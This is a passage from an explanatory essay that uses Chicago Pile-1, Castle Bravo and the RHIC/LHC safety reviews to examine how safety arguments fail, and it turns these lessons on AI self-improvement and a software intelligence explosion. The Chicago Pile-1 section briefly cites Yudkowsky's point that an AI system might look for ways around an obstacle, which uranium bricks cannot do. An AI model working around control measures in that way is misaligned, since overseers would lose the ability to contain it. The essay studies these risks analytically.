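and the growth time becomes 0.12/0.0006, or about 200 seconds. Fermi measured about two minutes. The estimate is somewhat long because the latest neutrons come from fissions that took place when the reaction was weaker, so they count for less than a simple average assumes. Even so, fewer than one neutron in a hundred slowed the growth by a factor of about 50.

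This made the pile easy to run. With a control strip one centimetre from its critical position, the growth time was nearly four hours. An operator could hold the power steady by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then, mostly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure.

The delay restrains the reaction only while k is below about 1.0065. Above that, the prompt neutrons, which appear at the moment of fission, can sustain the reaction by themselves. At k = 1.0006, the prompt neutrons alone have a k of only about 0.994, so the reaction cannot grow until the delayed neutrons arrive. In a draft description of the invention, Szilard (1943) distinguished two critical masses, one for all neutrons and one for the prompt neutrons alone, and advised staying between them and close to the lower.

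That interval was narrower than the group believed, because the 1942 measurement of the delayed share was too high. The original plan called for a full sphere about 390 centimetres in radius. If its materials had performed as well on average as those in the finished pile, k with the cadmium out would have been roughly 1.008, which was within the margin measured in 1942 but outside the real one. Measurements on the test piles had also underestimated k, so the two most important measurements both made the pile look safer than it was. Neither error caused an accident, because the group checked the pile every day and stopped building one layer past the threshold.

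### What the method needed

The method depended on measuring the settled neutron count while k was still below 1, and on a theory that linked the count to k. The count also had to change smoothly with the pile's size, so that readings from a smaller pile helped predict how a larger one would behave. Finally, the steps had to be small and reversible. A layer of bricks raised k only slightly, and one strip of cadmium could undo the change within moments.

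A measured k has an advantage over a calculated one because the neutron count in Chicago included the effect of every process at work in the pile, even any that nobody had thought of. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had to list every reaction that might heat the air, and their safety factor did not account for any they missed.

### Yudkowsky's comparison with AI

Yudkowsky used the pile in 2013 to explain how improvements to an AI system could lead to further improvements. He described k as something like the return on investment for neutrons. He had already used the pile in a blog post, *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, as an example of how a regular cycle can produce a sudden change. In the 2013 paper he argued that Fermi could approach the threshold safely because he already understood neutrons and uranium. If Fermi had assumed that the neutron count would keep behaving as it had, or had piled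 up bricks to see what happened, the result could have been a disaster. Researchers have no such understanding of how hard it is to improve an AI system, so Yudkowsky did not expect predictions as exact as Fermi's. He hoped only to settle broader questions, such as whether self-improvement could become supercritical at all.

Fermi's data imply a neutron generation time of about 1.5 milliseconds, so without delayed neutrons the reaction would have doubled every 1.7 seconds. Yudkowsky's figure of a tenth of a second is too short, since it would require a generation time of about 0.09 milliseconds. His point about the importance of delayed neutrons still holds.

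*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, extends the argument by attributing the safe outcome to understanding and claiming that inspectors and rulebooks would have achieved little without it. This undervalues the procedure. Because of Fermi's understanding, the group knew what to plot and where to stop, but some of their numbers were wrong, and the daily checks kept those errors harmless.

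Delayed neutrons are the strongest part of the comparison with AI. Yudkowsky calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, without waiting for new chip factories. Construction times will slow this loop if it needs new hardware to sustain itself, much as delayed neutrons slowed the pile, but not if software improvements alone can sustain it. Before they started, the Chicago group had a measurement of the share of neutrons that were delayed, but AI developers have no comparably direct measurement of how much of the loop depends on hardware.

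The measured approach transfers less well to AI. The work of human researchers could stand in for the background neutrons, and a developer could try to measure how much AI multiplies it. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI research is one attempt to define this quantity. But the measurement could take too long, because a subcritical process needs roughly 1/(1 − k) rounds to settle, or about a hundred at k = 0.99. The pile could complete a hundred generations in seconds, and even its slowest neutrons arrived within a few minutes. If a round of AI research takes three months, a hundred rounds take 25 years. Each new model also differs from the last, which is like changing the composition of the pile's bricks with every layer.

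Reversing a step is also harder with AI. A developer can limit a model to a few employees or withdraw it, but the ideas and code it has already contributed remain in use. Yudkowsky adds that an AI system might look for ways around an obstacle, depending on its goals, whereas uranium bricks do not try to push a control rod back out.

Even in Chicago, the measurements covered only the conditions in which the group made them. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that an unknown effect that raised k at higher neutron intensities could have caused an accident. Fermi's group kept the first run to half a watt and raised the power to 200 watts ten days later, so they would have met any such effect gradually, whereas bomb designers cannot raise a bomb's power in steps.

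## The Castle Bravo test and the reaction left out

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers had to calculate the yield, the total energy the bomb would release, before a single explosion showed whether they were right. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives their prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, where a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. Some other accounts give 5. The test yielded about 15 megatons and remains the largest nuclear explosion the United States has set off.

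Two Los Alamos physicists now reject the usual explanation that the designers left a nuclear reaction out of their calculation, so the lesson people draw from Bravo needs some care.

### Lithium as a fuel

Ivy Mike, the first full-scale American hydrogen device, used liquid deuterium as fuel and yielded 10.4 megatons when it was tested in November 1952. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that it weighed 80,000 pounds, needed refrigeration to very low temperatures and filled a three-storey building. No aircraft could have carried it, and after the Soviet Union tested a more practical device in August 1953, the American programme hurried to produce a hydrogen bomb that a plane could drop.

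Bravo's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid. Deuterium fuses most readily with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen, and lithium can produce the tritium during the explosion. Natural lithium is about 7.6% lithium-6, and the rest is another isotope, lithium-7. The designers counted on lithium-6, because physicists had known since 1935 that a neutron splits it into tritium and helium. But lithium enriched in lithium-6 was expensive and scarce. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which left 60% as lithium-7.

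The reactions that the designers relied on form a loop:

neutron + lithium-6 → tritium + helium (releases 4.8 MeV)

tritium + deuterium → helium + neutron (releases 17.6 MeV)

The first reaction uses one neutron to make one tritium nucleus, and the second uses that nucleus to make one neutron, so the gain per cycle, k, is at most 1. Some neutrons escape or hit something else, and other reactions in the bomb have to replace them.

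The designers expected lithium-7 to add almost nothing. When it absorbs a neutron it becomes lithium-8, which takes nearly a second to decay, and by then the explosion is long over. But the neutrons from fusion carry about 14 MeV, and a neutron with more than about 3 MeV can break lithium-7 apart:

neutron + lithium-7 → tritium + helium + neutron (absorbs about 2.5 MeV)

This reaction absorbs a little energy but makes tritium without using up the neutron. The slower neutron that comes out can then make more tritium from lithium-6. One fast neutron can therefore lead to two tritium nuclei, and k for the loop can exceed 1 until the fuel runs down or the bomb blows apart.

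Uranium surrounded the fuel, and fast neutrons can split even its most common isotope, uranium-238. In the usual account, the extra tritium caused more fusion, which released more fast neutrons, and these split more uranium. Uranium fission also produced much of the radioactive debris.

### What physicists knew about lithium-7

Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, trace the early measurements through laboratory reports. Few laboratories had a source of 14 MeV neutrons, and serious interest in how lithium behaves at that energy began only in 1953. Nobody had studied the lithium-7 reaction in detail by 1954, but Bates and Chadwick judge that physicists knew enough about how lithium-7 breaks up that they should have expected the reaction to make tritium.

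G. M. Frye, a Los Alamos physicist, published the first reported observation of the reaction in a paper dated 1 March 1954, the day of the test. Frye covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen, and estimated a cross section of 50 millibarns (thousandths of a barn). In July his colleague R. G. Thomas estimated 325 ± 75 millibarns for the whole reaction, and an experiment later that year found about 300. The modern value is 302. At 14 MeV, a lithium-7 nucleus is roughly ten times as likely as a lithium-6 nucleus to yield tritium.

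Thomas worked mostly from measurements that already existed, so someone could have made a good estimate at about the time of the test if they had thought the question important enough to ask.

### Doubts about the usual explanation

When Los Alamos physicists recalculated Bravo with modern computer codes, they found that the lithium-7 reactions added little to the yield. This contradicted the explanation in internal Los Alamos documents and popular histories that lithium-7 caused the unexpectedly high yield. Bates and Chadwick therefore asked the Livermore laboratory for an independent check, which gave a similar answer. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other weakness in the original calculation, perhaps in the equations of state, which describe how materials behave under extreme pressure and heat. Few documents record how the designers resolved the discrepancy at the time, and its cause may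 never be fully understood.

This finding deserves considerable weight because the weapons laboratories hold design data that nobody else has, but that also makes it hard for outsiders to check. The article gives no figure for lithium-7's contribution, and the two laboratories probably relied on much the same nuclear data. People still repeat the older story that lithium-7 almost tripled the yield, as the physicist Michael Nielsen does in *Which Future?* (2026), a talk on the risks of advanced AI.

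If the older story is right, the designers' list of reactions was incomplete, and neither rechecking the arithmetic nor measuring the listed reactions more accurately would have corrected their answer. If the equations of state were to blame, the designers had listed the right process but given it the wrong values. Pessimistic inputs, like those in the 1946 calculation for the atmosphere, are a good defence against wrong values. They protect against a missing process only by luck, because nobody can say how large a margin it would need.

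Bravo's designers could have put an upper bound on its yield without a complete list of reactions, because the fuel contained a fixed amount of energy however it burned. Unofficial estimates put the fuel at about 390 kilograms. If all of it had fused into helium, it would have released about 19 megatons, and fission of the uranium would have added more. This upper bound would not have helped the designers predict the likely yield, but it would have been much more useful for deciding whom to evacuate.

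### Fallout on the inhabited atolls

Planners had been more cautious before Ivy Mike. They expected 10 megatons but allowed for a small chance of 50, and they moved the people of Ujelang, the nearest inhabited atoll, onto a ship. They also considered whether the explosion could cause a tsunami or cool the climate, and judged both dangers small. Mike yielded almost exactly what they had expected. Most of its radioactive debris seemed to disappear into the upper atmosphere, and Ujelang received no measurable fallout.

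According to Kunkle and Ristvet, that success made the fears about Mike look unrealistic. Military budgets were also shrinking, so the planners of the 1954 tests resolved to make every effort to avoid evacuating islanders. They moved nobody off the nearby atolls before Bravo.

The fallout reached several inhabited atolls within hours and overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. The task force evacuated Rongerik, where American servicemen ran a station, and then Rongelap and Utirik. The people of Rongelap, 125 miles from the explosion, waited two days for evacuation. Many islanders suffered radiation sickness, and by 1963 some had begun to develop thyroid tumours. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission let 82 people return to Rongelap. Some of their staple foods had disappeared and others made them ill, and they eventually had to leave again. By 1995 a tribunal had awarded $43.2 million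 to 1,196 claimants from the Marshall Islands.

The fallout also reached the men running the test. The firing crew, in a bunker on Bikini Atoll, shut themselves in for several hours while the radiation above them reached 25 roentgens an hour. (Without treatment, a whole-body dose of around 400 roentgens within a short time kills about half the people exposed.) The crew of a Navy tanker, the *Patapsco*, had no radiation detectors and at first thought the dust was harmless. Later estimates of their dose range from 3.3 to 18 roentgens.

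The Japanese fishing boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* was also within range. All 23 of its crew developed acute radiation sickness, and the radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died about six months later. The United States eventually paid Japan $15.3 million in compensation. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

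The later tests in the same series suggest that the unexpected yield was only part of the cause of this harm.

| Test | Yield (megatons) | Dose at Rongelap (roentgens) | Dose at Utirik (roentgens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bravo | 15 | 180 | 22 |
| Romeo | 11 | 11 | 1.2 |
| Koon | 0.11 | 6 | 0.7 |
| Union | 6.9 | 3.4 | 0.1 |
| Yankee | 13.5 | 1.7 | 0.33 |
| Nectar | 1.69 | 0.3 | 0.05 |

*Figures from Kunkle and Ristvet. Doses are estimates for a person who stayed on the atoll throughout, and exclude radiation from material inside the body.*

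Yankee released nearly as much energy as Bravo, but its fallout would have given a person on Rongelap about a hundredth of the dose. The winds differed from test to test, and Yankee exploded on a barge in the lagoon, while Bravo exploded on a reef and threw up a large amount of pulverised coral.

The fallout forecast was also flawed. Based on winds measured 45 minutes before the explosion, it had the line of heaviest fallout passing 45 miles from Rongelap at its closest. The planners' hazard sector started out 15 miles wide, but the cloud was about 60 miles across within ten minutes. Much of the cloud had risen into the stratosphere, where debris can remain for months or years. Kunkle and Ristvet think the key to the contamination was that this debris came down sooner than expected.

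The planners had underestimated a route by which radioactive material could reach people, and the apparent evidence that they could safely discount it came largely from one earlier test. This failure is better documented than the one involving lithium-7. A correct yield prediction might have made the planners more careful, but it would not have corrected their belief about the stratosphere.

### Ord's comparison with the ignition calculation

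In his book on existential risk, *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord compares Bravo with the calculation of whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His main concern is model error, the possibility that the physicists had misunderstood the problem they were calculating. He points out that the same group ruled out ignition and got lithium-7 wrong. Nielsen makes the same comparison and is glad that the mistake was about lithium-7 rather than ignition.

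Bates and Chadwick's finding weakens the comparison only somewhat, because even if lithium-7 hardly mattered, the designers' prediction was still too low by a factor of more than two. Capable physicists with a strong reason to get the answer right made a large error about a thermonuclear reaction. If such calculations were 99.9% reliable, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be only about 0.2%.

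Two cases, however, are very little evidence of how often these calculations fail. If someone starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then after one success and one failure the estimated success rate is 50%, with a 95% range from about 9% to 91%.

The two cases are also not a random sample. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would be here to record the mistake, so survivors will always find that the ignition calculation succeeded. Later measurements of nitrogen are better evidence that it was right. Bravo is famous because the prediction failed. Finding a real success rate would require collecting the predictions for many tests before looking at the results. Mike's yield and the judgement about tsunamis would count as successes. Koon would probably count as a failure in the opposite direction from Bravo, since its fuel compressed poorly and it released only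 0.11 megatons.

The two calculations also had different authors and purposes. Marshall Holloway led the thermonuclear design staff at Los Alamos in the Bravo period, eight years after Konopinski, Marvin and Teller wrote their ignition report, so "the same group" is true of the laboratory more than of the people. The Bravo designers wanted the most likely yield, and an error in either direction would have been unwelcome. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller exaggerated the danger on purpose. An error in the energy gain as large as Bravo's would have pushed their smallest safety factor, 1.6, below 1 only if it came on top of that exaggeration.

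Ord's argument is therefore more useful as a warning than as an estimate. Bravo shows that confidence in the people and the arithmetic is not enough, but we can't use it to estimate the probability that the ignition argument was flawed. Later researchers tried to include that probability in a formula, using the safety reviews of particle colliders as their main example.

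## Collider safety reviews and the chance that the argument is wrong

Two colliders prompted most of this work. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, collides gold nuclei at nearly the speed of light. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN, does the same with protons and lead nuclei at higher energies. Before each machine started, some people feared that a single collision could set off a process that would consume the planet.

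Johnson's *The Black Hole Case* (2009) traces the main worry about RHIC to a reply meant to reassure. In 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter asking whether RHIC might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that RHIC might make strangelets, lumps of a new form of matter. He thought a disaster implausible, but the press took up the idea, and Brookhaven's director asked a committee that included Wilczek to review the danger.

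### Three disasters

Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third kind, the strange quark, and in 1984 Edward Witten suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A small lump of strange matter, called a strangelet, would attract a positively charged nucleus if its own charge were negative, then absorb the nucleus and become positive. It could then capture electrons, turn negative again and absorb another nucleus. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues point out in the committee's paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, that a larger strangelet has more quarks available to capture electrons, so it would grow exponentially. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) estimate in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* that the Earth could end up as a ball about 100 metres in radius. A strangelet with a positive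 charge would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei.

A black hole that did not evaporate could also grow, since each gain in mass would let it pull in more of the surrounding matter.

The third possibility was vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state. If a collision pushed a tiny region into a lower-energy state, that region would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

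### Arguments from theory

To rule out black holes, Jaffe's committee assumed that all the energy of a collision between gold nuclei was concentrated in the smallest volume the collision could define. On a scale where 1 means a black hole, the result was 10⁻²², and the committee saw no point in refining such a small number.

A strangelet disaster could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to come to rest, its stable form were negatively charged, and a collision could make it. The committee thought all four conditions unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets would be cold objects and gold collisions are extremely hot.

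They also made a numerical estimate. Debris from a collision sometimes sticks together into small nuclei. A deuteron, which contains one proton and one neutron, appears about once per collision. Data from an older Brookhaven accelerator show that each further proton or neutron makes a lump about 50 times rarer, and the committee allowed another factor of 5 for each strange quark. A strangelet as heavy as 20 protons and neutrons, with 22 strange quarks and a charge of −1, would then appear in a fraction of collisions equal to

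0.02¹⁸ × 0.2²² ≈ 10⁻⁴⁶

RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the chance of making at least one such strangelet is about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. The exponent is unreliable because it is extrapolated from light nuclei to an object nobody has seen, but the estimate could be too low by many orders of magnitude and still be reassuring.

The black hole calculation shows how such a margin can disappear. According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), advances in string theory later undermined Wilczek's assumptions. If space has extra dimensions too small to notice, gravity could be far stronger at short distances, and the LHC might be able to make microscopic black holes. The arithmetic behind the figure of 10⁻²² was correct, but the theory of gravity it relied on might not apply at that scale.

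### Cosmic rays as a natural precedent

The other kind of argument relies on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter for billions of years. If far more collisions have happened in nature than a machine will ever produce, and none caused a disaster, the machine is probably safe too.

The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees applied this argument to vacuum decay in 1983. A decay anywhere in the region from which light has had time to reach us would already have destroyed us. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei at RHIC energies have occurred in that region. Dividing RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by this number gives a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶ on the chance that RHIC triggers a decay. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, and a gold collision involves two of them, so the bound for gold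 is 10¹⁰ times weaker, or 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

Strangelets are harder to bound in this way. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it and its soil contains iron, so cosmic rays have caused about 10²⁸ iron collisions there. But a cosmic ray strikes a stationary target, so any strangelet it creates keeps moving fast and may break up in the soil. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. The committee assumed that only one lunar strangelet in a million would survive, so the 10²⁸ collisions count as only 10²². Since the Moon still exists, the chance of a dangerous strangelet per collision is probably below about 10⁻²², and the risk over RHIC's lifetime is below 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

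| Lunar collisions used for the comparison | Effective number | Bound on the risk over RHIC's lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

*Figures from Jaffe and colleagues. "Gold" includes all nuclei of similar or greater charge. "Lower energy" is that of the older Brookhaven accelerator.*

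The bound vanishes for the collisions most like RHIC's. Jaffe's committee preferred the first row because it expected collisions to make more strangelets at lower energies, and iron collisions to make them nearly as well as gold collisions. Its strongest lunar bound therefore depends on the theory the bound was supposed to support.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz tried to avoid this dependence. They assumed that strangelets form only when very heavy nuclei collide at RHIC energies or above, and that they emerge only at rest relative to the collision's centre. The Moon then provides no useful evidence, because any strangelet produced there would break up. So they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on in space. These collisions are rare, but slow strangelets from them would stay in the gas between the stars until a new star formed from it. The strangelets would then convert the star to strange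 matter, releasing at least as much energy as a supernova.

Let p be the chance that one collision makes a slow strangelet. By their estimate, a star would collect about 10¹⁶p strangelets from gas that had been accumulating them for 10 billion years. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ stars, so strangelets would destroy about 2.5 × 10¹⁶p of them a year. Such a galaxy has fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. This gives

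2.5 × 10¹⁶p < 0.0025, so p < 10⁻¹⁹

At 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars very slowly, the bound would be about 100 times weaker.

Jaffe's committee also found a gap in this argument. Suppose a strangelet lasted more than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form. One made at RHIC could come to rest and start growing, while those made in space would decay harmlessly. The committee considered this highly contrived, but conceded that under worst-case assumptions there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit". In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) described ways the bounds could fail, but stressed that these did not affect the theoretical arguments.

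For the LHC, the supernova argument is much weaker. The LHC's lead nuclei have about 30 times as much energy as RHIC's gold, and cosmic rays of that energy are so much rarer that the safety margin falls by a factor of about 53,000. Over ten years of similar running, the bound would be only about one in a thousand. Dar and colleagues themselves recommended finding a better argument. The *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) could draw on RHIC data that had strengthened the theoretical case that such collisions do not make strangelets.

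This kind of argument depends on a long record of the same process occurring naturally, and no such record exists for AI systems that help build their successors.

### Black holes at the LHC

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, gave a series of arguments, each of which applies if the previous one fails. They began with Stephen Hawking's finding that black holes evaporate, which implies that a microscopic one should disappear in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Some assumptions in Hawking's original derivation now appear invalid, but several other derivations give the same result.

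They then supposed that Hawking was wrong and the black holes were stable. Most would start out with an electric charge, because they would form from charged quarks, and charged particles slow down as they pass through matter. Cosmic rays would have made the same black holes long ago. The Earth would have stopped the lighter ones and the Sun the heavier ones, yet the Earth and the Sun are still here.

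Finally, they supposed that the black holes were stable but lost their charge. This combination is odd because the process that would remove the charge follows from much the same quantum principles as evaporation. Neutral black holes made by cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth and the Sun, while a slow one from the LHC might stay inside the Earth. Giddings and Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, remains of dead stars that are dense enough to stop even neutral black holes.

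How fast such a black hole would grow depends on the crossover radius, the distance at which gravity returns to its familiar strength. If this radius is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), a black hole would take billions of years to grow inside the Earth, longer than the solar system will last. Above 200 ångströms, the worst cases take only around 100,000 years. But if the radius were more than about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers know to be at least a billion years old. So at every possible radius, either the black hole would grow too slowly to endanger the Earth or those stars would not have survived, and between 15 and 200 ångströms both arguments apply.

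Giddings and Mangano assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, so they erred towards overstating the danger in both calculations, as the 1946 report on the atmosphere had done. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, extended the analysis to a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy and ruled out stable charged black holes there.

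### How small a risk is small enough

Even if the bounds are correct, they may not be low enough. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent multiplied the bounds by the world's population, then about 6 billion, to get expected deaths. The supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows up to 120, and a lunar bound of 10⁻⁵ allows up to 60,000. Kent argued that nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Standard risk analysis treats a small chance of killing everyone as at least as bad as the certain death of the expected number of people.

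For comparison, he used British nuclear waste policy, under which the risk of killing about five people should be no more than one in a million per year. Scaled to the world's population, that limit is about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Including future generations, which he put very roughly at 10¹⁷ lives, lowers it to about 10⁻²² per year.

Kent also objected to how the physicists had described their results. In the first version of their paper, Jaffe's committee said that bounds of one in 10,000 and one in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent criticised this claim, the committee withdrew it, tightened the bounds and said it was not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. Kent understood that the American government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and he knew of no effort to seek authorisation again. Dar and colleagues had said that RHIC could safely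 run for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their bound allowed, RHIC would be expected to destroy the Earth about once in that time.

Alvaro De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply a bound on the risk by the world's population. That objection would be fair if anyone treated the product as a forecast, but Kent stressed that the bounds are not estimates and that the true risk may be zero. The product is the largest expected loss consistent with the evidence, so it is a fair test of whether the bound is reassuring without relying on theory. Others argued that an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ a year. Kent replied that one danger, however large, does not justify adding another that people could avoid.

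### Observer selection

*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) identifies a different problem with the argument from natural precedent. Observers can only exist in places that have not been destroyed. Even if vacuum decay sterilised the average region of space every 10,000 years, any observer would live in a region that had escaped so far. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

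They looked for evidence without this bias. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole or strange matter in 4.6 billion years, and people on Earth could have survived to notice if one had. Vacuum decay would leave no survivors, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If decay were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before it reached them. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes happened more often than about once in 1.1 billion years on average, the chance of finding ourselves on a planet that formed so late would be below 0.1%.

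This limits natural catastrophes to about one per billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Brookhaven review's estimate that nature would trigger such events at least 1,000 times as often as an accelerator would, and calculated an accelerator risk of at most 10⁻¹² per year.

In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent argues that the Earth's age does not show this. If strangelets or asteroids destroy existing planets at a constant rate, a planet has the same chance of surviving its first few billion years whenever it forms, so frequent catastrophes would not make early planets more common among observers. The objection is sound for those dangers. It is weaker for vacuum decay, which would stop later planets from forming in the region at all, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the Earth's formation date for that case. Kent also argues that, on the review's most cautious assumptions,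 natural events might be only 10 times as frequent as artificial ones, and that even a risk of 10⁻¹² per year is a thousand times higher than his proposed limit.

### The formula for flawed arguments

RHIC had been running for five years before anyone published the correction for observer selection. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) used that delay as evidence that expert reviewers can miss a serious flaw. They argued that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster assuming its own argument is sound.

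Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Either A is true or it is false, so the probability of X is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then a disaster would have only a one in a thousand chance of happening. The total is

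10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. A smaller claimed risk would hardly change the total. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC. With the same doubts about the argument, the total would still be about one in a million. If physicists declare a disaster impossible, as Bethe did for the atmosphere, the first term is zero and the second does not change. The same holds for any safety argument, including a safety case for an AI system.

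To estimate how often arguments fail, Ord and colleagues looked at retractions. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers are retracted, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Theoretical physics may well be more reliable than biomedicine, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction.

They also split the chance that an argument is sound into three parts:

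P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. Ord and colleagues count the Castle Bravo nuclear test as a failure of the model, though they rely on the lithium-7 explanation that Los Alamos physicists now doubt. Calculations also fail, more often than people expect. The supernova argument takes about 30 steps. A 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error, far larger than the 2 × 10⁻⁹ annual risk the argument was meant to establish. Even Kent copied a risk bound at twice its true value in his paper, an error he corrected in 2015.

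The hardest number to estimate is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues illustrated this with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths for the LHC, which allows a total risk of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk of catastrophe in that case would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument.

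This is the most disputable step in their case. A mistake in a proof of safety does not make the danger likely. Even if Giddings and Mangano had made an error about white dwarfs, a disaster would still require the LHC to produce black holes that were stable, neutral and slow enough to stay in the Earth. Someone could reasonably put the risk of disaster, if the argument is flawed, well below 0.15%, but they would need to give their reasons, which could also be wrong.

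One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimated risk as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil is just as likely to end the world as dropping it. They also apply the formula to their own argument, and conclude that a reader who is 90% sure the argument is wrong, and would otherwise accept the report's one in a billion, should still put the risk at about one in ten million.

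Adding independent arguments reduces the chance that a safety case is wrong. If three arguments each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. Ord and colleagues praised Giddings and Mangano for combining arguments in this way, but the arguments are not fully independent, because evaporation and the loss of charge depend on related quantum principles. Kent had noticed the same weakness in the safety case for RHIC. If physicists were wrong about how strangelets behave, the bounds they had derived from the Moon and from supernovae could both be wrong.

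## Estimating returns to research once AI does all of it

Economists and forecasters have used a few decades of records on human AI researchers to estimate what would happen after AI systems took over every research task. The records show how much progress the researchers made and how many of them it took. They are the nearest equivalent in AI research to the billions of years of cosmic rays that collider physicists could check their theories against.

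In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating through better software alone once AI does all the research. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

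Eth and Davidson use a count of research papers to illustrate how growing research capacity competes with the rising difficulty of further gains. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software. The same hardware can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing. But if each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes six weeks and the third less than five. If that pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit into eight months.

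### The Jones equation

The same contest appears in an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research produces new ideas:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is below 1, doubling L less than doubles the speed of progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is above zero and L stays constant, the percentage growth rate of A falls as A rises.

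Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers the hardware can run, so L is proportional to A. Replacing L with A and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another constant. The growth rate rises with A only if λ is larger than β. The condition for an explosion is therefore

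r = λ/β > 1

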